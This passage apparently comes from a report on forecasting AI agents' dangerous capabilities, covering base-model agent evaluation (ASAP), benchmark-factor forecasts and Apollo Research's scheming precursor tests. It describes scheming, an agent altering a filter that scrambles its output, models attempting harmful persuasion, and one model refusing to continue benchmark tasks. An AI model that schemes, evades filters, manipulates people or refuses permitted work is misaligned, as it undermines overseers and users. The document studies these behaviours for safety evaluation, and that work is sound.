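Base models can do better as agents than the five zeros suggest. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ASAP, which treats an agent's log as a document for the base model to continue. Each step has a heading for the model's thoughts and a pair of tags around its command. The software runs the command, adds the output to the log, and lets the model continue.

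The model first reads three steps from a stronger model's run, which show it the format and may point to relevant files. Qin and colleagues also tried longer excerpts, but some revealed parts of the solution. The software gives the model one hint if it tries to finish without editing anything, and another if it keeps repeating a command.

In a test on 100 problems, Qwen 3.5 35B solved 4% when the log was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% when it was in ASAP's format. Even with no opening steps from another model, it solved 24%. A base model's score of zero may therefore be due more to how testers ran it than to what it can do.

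Qin and colleagues used ASAP to follow a 30-billion-parameter model of their own through five stages of pretraining. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.15% at the end of the second stage to 27.30% at the end of the third. The third stage was the first to include text resembling agents' runs, but it also lengthened the training sequences from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so either change or both could have caused the increase.

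Comparisons within a stage are cleaner because the training method changes less. The researchers tested the model twice in each of the first four stages, two-thirds of the way through and at the end, and compared the gains with those on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code.

| Last third of | Gain in ASAP success rate (points) | Gain on conventional benchmarks (points) |
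|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 2.23 | 0.25 |
| Stage 2 | 0.73 | 2.31 |
| Stage 3 | 4.35 | 0.09 |
| Stage 4 | 1.10 | −0.13 |

Each ASAP success rate comes from eight runs on each of 500 problems, so gains of about a point may be partly noise. The gain in the third stage is too large to be explained by noise, and a developer who tracked only the conventional benchmarks would have missed it.

This is evidence against relying on those benchmarks, but not against relying on loss, which the comparison didn't include. Loss on held-out agent runs might well have fallen sharply when similar runs entered the training data.

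Running the model also distinguishes learning the format from learning to do the job, which a single loss figure can't do. In the second stage, the share of valid commands rose from 80% to 97%, but only 36% of runs ended in a patch that the software could apply. By the end of the third stage, 64% did, and the model tested its work more often.

ASAP scores also have limits as predictions. Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same light fine-tuning and found that their ranking stayed the same, but they treat this only as a consistency check. Under ASAP, the base versions of Qwen 3.5 35B and MiMo-V2.5 solved 34% and 38% of the problems. After their developers' own post-training, and with the usual agent software, they solved 49% and 74%, so the gap between them grew from 4 points to 25. Both finished models were about twice as likely as their base versions to revise the code after a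 failed test, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training improves recovery from errors. Cursor had ignored base models' scores on agent benchmarks because it had found that reinforcement learning can change these abilities drastically.

### What these methods need

The work on coding agents had three advantages that the four hazards may lack:

- A verifier. Automatic tests could decide whether a program worked, and software could run them again from any point in a run.
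- Successful runs by stronger models. These gave Yu and colleagues actions to score and gave ASAP its opening steps.
- Similar post-training. A base model's score can predict the finished agent only if later training improves different models in roughly similar ways.

The table compares these conditions with the four hazards.

| Hazard | Verifier | Successful runs by stronger models | Similar post-training |
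|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step cyber operations | Usually available | Available for tasks that some model has completed | Plausible within one company |
| Persuasion | Only people's responses | Transcripts exist, but listeners differ | Has a large effect on results |
| Targeted manipulation | Judges can label tactics, but not their effect on the person | Usually none for the person concerned | Can create or remove the behaviour |
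| Tacit procedural skill | Physical results, usually slow | Few records, with much left out | Plausible for the advice, but the novice also matters |

Of these hazards, cyber operations are the most similar to ordinary programming. A program can check whether an agent has reproduced a known software flaw, and IQuest Research already includes security tasks with automatic verifiers in its training. But finding the decisive step may be harder than in ordinary programming. Suppose an agent finds a password at step 10 and uses it at step 50 to take over the last machine. A verifier that checks only for control of that machine would identify step 50 as decisive, although the difficult part was finding the password. Testers would need checkpoints along the way, and an agent might take a route that avoids them.

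The need for stronger models is a more basic problem. In the coding experiments, the runs came from models more capable than those being ranked. The company with the most capable model has no stronger one to supply runs, and it most needs a warning about new dangers. It could record human experts instead, but an attack that nobody has carried out would have no successful run to score.

In persuasion, the verifier is a person's answer or action. Nobody can return a listener to an earlier point in a conversation, so there is no reliable way to find which message changed the listener's mind. Training models to give higher probability to replies that had persuaded people also did little to make the models more persuasive in the UK political experiments.

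Targeted manipulation most clearly fails all three conditions. Judges can label a reply as exploitative without knowing whether it would work on the person who reads it. The experiment with simulated therapy users also showed that whether a model attempts manipulation depends heavily on training after pretraining, which a base model's likelihoods can't reflect.

A test of laboratory skill eventually has a clear outcome, since the cells either grow or die. But researchers can't easily return a culture to an earlier state to test each step. Loss on an expert's corrections might still rank models by the quality of their advice, though not by how well a novice could use it. Robotic laboratories that keep full records could meet more of the conditions, but mainly for work that robots can do.

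### Ranking models and setting a danger threshold

A developer choosing a base model only needs to know which one is better. Judging whether the finished model will cross a danger threshold requires knowing how capable it will be, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. The correlation would stay the same if every model's success rate fell by half, or if every weak model became strong without overtaking the others.

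Nemotron 3 Nano scored 28.5% on SWE-bench Verified after the shared fine-tuning and 38.8% after its developer's own post-training. Both versions came from the same base model, which had one score for its decisive actions. If the danger threshold were 35%, only the second version would exceed it.

For the ten models that Yu and colleagues studied, bits per byte on the decisive action had a linear correlation of 0.965 with SWE-bench Verified scores. A line fitted to predict those scores from bits per byte would typically miss by about 4 percentage points. For a similar new model near the middle of the range, the 95% prediction interval would extend about 9 points either way. That is accurate enough for many business decisions, but too imprecise to distinguish a 1% chance of completing an attack from a 10% chance. The most capable new model would also lie at the edge of the data or beyond it,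 where the line is least reliable.

A ranking of base models could still help developers decide what to test first. Suppose a company's new base model predicts the decisive actions in recorded intrusions better than an earlier one whose post-trained version could already complete an attack on a cyber range. The company has good reason to test the new model early, even if it can't say how often an attack would succeed. A worse score would be a weaker reason to delay testing, because better post-training or a larger token budget could make up the difference.

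## Whether general capability scores predict interactive hazards

A general capability score can warn of an interactive hazard without measuring it, as long as the two rise together. In a primary school, for example, a child's height is a fair guide to how well the child reads, because both increase with age. If language models' abilities also rise together, one broad score might show roughly when to expect a model that can break into networks or talk people into things.

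### A few factors behind many scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum, roughly an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which gave extra weight to reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

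To predict success on a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve to these factors. In most of their experiments it amounts to

success rate ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

S₁ to S₃ are the model's three factor scores, and the β's and α are estimated from models whose success rates are already known. If the sum in brackets rises from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, the success rate rises from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. A skill can therefore seem to appear suddenly while the ability behind it rises steadily, and results from weak models may be enough to predict it.

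The researchers tried this on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks for agents. They set aside the top tenth of the models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the curve to the rest. The curve accurately predicted the missing scores, even though the models it was fitted to scored much lower. This result is impressive, but it is based on only three predictions.

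Within one family of models, the main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Loss falls as computing power grows, so it could probably replace the general score within a family. Across families, computing power predicted the factor much less well because some developers got more ability out of the same amount. Ruan and colleagues didn't use loss as a predictor, so their success in predicting agent performance is evidence for benchmark scores and only indirect evidence for likelihood.

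Tests also become less useful as models improve. HumanEval had a large weight in the predictions for agents in 2024, but it has since become so easy that it no longer separates strong models.

### Forecasts for 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) used a similar method to forecast agents' scores nearly a year ahead. Its general score was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses and pick the better one. The best models' ratings had risen over time along a nearly straight line, which the researchers extended to a future date. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the projected rating into a success rate.

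The first test of the method used past results from 38 models. For the best models, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predictions based on the date alone. But none of the six benchmarks involved agents, and some of the predictions were for scores only about two months ahead.

They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. The lower one assumed simple agent software, which they had run with 17 models. The higher one also used the best published results, many of which came from software designed for the benchmark.

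| Forecast | Predicted | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Best agents, start of 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Simple agents, start of 2026 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Best agents reach 90% | About March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Simple agents reach 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored the 80.9%, and ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* called the model the new state of the art. A dated list in There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* shows no higher score before April. Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% that month, according to insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

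In February 2026, SWE-bench's maintainers ran current models with the same minimal agent. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) welcomed the results because the models' developers had not reported them. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 first with 76.8%. By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with a minimal agent, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it had become too easy (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

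The forecast for the best agents was fairly accurate. It was six points too high for January and about a month off on when they would reach 90%. The forecast for simple agents was 23 points too low and put the 90% mark at least sixteen months too late, so a warning with that error would have come long after agents gained the ability.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might underestimate models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's then-new o1. Almost all their data came from models that had improved mainly through more pretraining. The comparison isn't exact, since their software stopped after 50 messages and several of the February models used high reasoning settings. But these differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points.

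They also expected the agent software to matter much more than it did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved about 33% of the problems with their simple program and 62.2% with the best public one. But for Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between the simple program and the highest published score was only four points. Perhaps developers had trained the newer models to do on their own what elaborate software used to make them do.

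The same researchers forecast that agents would solve 55% to 66% of Cybench, a set of cyber-security challenges, by January 2026. Armadin's success on every public cyber benchmark suggests that this forecast was also too low, but its agents had extra help, so their results aren't a fair test.

Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score may not predict performance on similar work. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored about the same in the February run, at 76.8% and 75.6%. On a separate set of programming problems, listed in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, they solved 43.8% and 52.9%.

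### Choosing a hundred cheap questions

Developers can predict a new model's score as an agent from cheaper tests, without extrapolating over time. *PACE* describes a way to choose the test questions from a pool of about 44,000 items in 19 benchmarks, none of which requires running an agent. One rule picks the items that rank known models most like the agent benchmark does. Another multiplies this agreement by how much an item contributes to the main patterns of variation in the pool. A regression then predicts a model's agent score from its results on 100 chosen items.

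For each of 14 models, the researchers chose the items and fitted the regression using only the other 13, then predicted that model's score.

| Agent benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with tools) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

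The predictions were off by an average of 3.8 points and cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. But small errors were easy to achieve because the models' scores were fairly close together. One alternative regression was off by only 7.5 points on average, even though its predictions had no correlation with the true ranking. SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error in the table and also the least accurate predicted ranking.

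With 44,000 items and only 14 models, many items will match the right ranking by chance. A standard method that chose items and fitted weights together came within 0.5 points for the models used to fit it, but was off by 5.7 points on new models. Doing the two steps separately reduced this problem but did not remove it.

At least 63 of the 100 items chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, which involves only text, came from tests of understanding pictures and web pages. These items happened to separate the strongest of the 14 models, though fixing a bug in a text file does not plausibly depend on solving visual puzzles. If a developer improved only its model's visual understanding, the predicted score for fixing bugs would probably rise.

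The test on unseen models was also easier than it sounds, because 11 of the 14 came from a company with another model in the set, so the regression had usually been fitted to a closely related model. The researchers acknowledge that errors may be larger for a model with a new architecture or training method, and that a developer who knew the 100 questions could train for them. All the agent scores came from one agent program, and none of the benchmarks measured a hazard.

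### Models that are already close together

Qin and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ruan's group. Besides finding that the six models with almost equal MMLU scores ended up 30 points apart as agents, they compared base models' scores on five general tests with the finished versions' scores on programming, command-line and customer-service tasks. Most of the correlations were negative. For example, GLM-4.5 fixed bugs about as well as two models that scored above 92 on school mathematics, though its own mathematics score was below 80.

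The disagreement largely disappears once the range of models is taken into account. Height is a poor guide to reading among children in a single class, however well it works across the school. If r is the correlation across all models, and the general scores in a smaller group vary only u times as much, the correlation within the group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, r′ is only 0.38. Ruan's set of models ranged from tiny ones to some of the largest open ones, while most of the models in the later comparison scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU. A narrow range can't turn a positive correlation negative, but chance can when the sample has a dozen models or fewer.

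Leading companies release models of similar general ability within months of each other, and safety decisions are usually about which of these models need stronger safeguards. A correlation between capability scores and hazards across five years of models is little help in making those decisions.

Qin's group also noticed that a few models did well on all the agent tasks. Acting as an agent may depend on a common factor that ordinary exams no longer measure. If so, scores on other interactive tests would be better predictors than exam scores.

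### Early-warning tests for scheming

Testers can also build a warning test for a specific danger. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) examines how well this worked for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with those of developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of two abilities that it thought a scheming model would need. In one test, the agent had to write an email containing a word that a filter kept scrambling, so it had to notice the filter and change it. In another, the agent had to order party supplies without letting the user find out their baby's sex. That December, Apollo published tests of scheming itself.

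It later ran 22 models on both sets, 100 times per test. General capability correlated with the precursor results at 0.816, but with the scheming results at only 0.412, which wasn't statistically significant. The 95% interval for the scheming correlation runs from about −0.01 to 0.71, so a moderately strong relation is still possible.

To use precursor tests as an alarm for scheming, Apollo needed a threshold. It hoped to find, for instance, that no model scoring below 0.3 on the precursors scored above 0.1 on scheming. It tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each of three difficulty levels. Many useful pairs missed models that schemed, and the pairs that rarely missed any were often almost trivial because they only ruled out very high scheming scores. The easy precursor tests had some predictive value, but the hard ones had none or were misleading. Apollo thinks the hard tests depended too much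 on one unexpected insight, such as realising that something was altering the agent's own output.

Apollo Research calls this a small piece of evidence and admits that both sets of tests had flaws. Still, specialists designed these interactive tests to warn of this one danger, whereas general exams are neither interactive nor designed for that purpose. Apollo suspects that part of the problem is that its scheming tests measure willingness as well as ability. It advises testers to measure the dangerous capability directly where they can.

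### Specialisation, software and other people

A developer can deliberately break the correlation between general capability scores and a particular hazard by training a model harder on one kind of work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as the new leader on tests of coding and knowledge work but still behind Mythos 5 on cyber-security. Ranking the two models by coding would have put Opus 5 first, even though it is less capable of cyber-attacks.

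Models can also change rank when they are run with different agent software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76% of SWE-bench Verified with one program, ahead of four Chinese models listed in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, but 68.4% with another, slightly behind all four. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI reported 88 for GPT-5.5. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives it 81 to 83 with the software Anthropic used for its own models, which narrows or reverses its lead over them. The same comparison lists Claude Fable 5 at 84.3, but an older model took over in about a fifth of its runs after Fable 5 refused to continue.

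When success depends on a person, a better model may not get a better result. Perfect advice barely helped the novice baker, who still had to describe the dough and handle it. General capability could keep rising with almost no effect on that kind of outcome. The correlation between capability and outcome could also change abruptly if the result no longer depended on the person's skill, for instance because a robot did the work.

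### What is known for each hazard

The best evidence that general capability scores correlate with interactive hazards comes from cyber operations, where models have improved at about the same pace as on software tasks. But the correlation has not been precise enough to base warnings on, as AISI's missed forecast for Zero Energy showed.

Researchers have shown a modest correlation between persuasiveness and scale, but only among models that received identical post-training. The order of the models also changes with the prompt, so a fixed ranking by general ability can't be right for every prompt.

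General ability plausibly helps a model succeed at targeted manipulation, but nobody has tested this by comparing how much weaker and stronger models harm susceptible people. The evidence contradicts a useful correlation between general ability and how often models attempt manipulation. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 on a general index of ten benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 70. Yet in Kowal and colleagues' tests, Gemini attempted harmful persuasion much more often than the other two, whichever reasoning setting it used. Those tests didn't involve targeting, but models also differed widely in the customer-service experiments, which did.

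The correlation between general capability and tacit procedural skill is only assumed. Scores on written biology tests have risen with general capability, but the physical trial didn't compare stronger models with weaker ones. To test whether laboratory success also rises, researchers would have to give groups of novices models of different strength and compare how often each group's cells grow.
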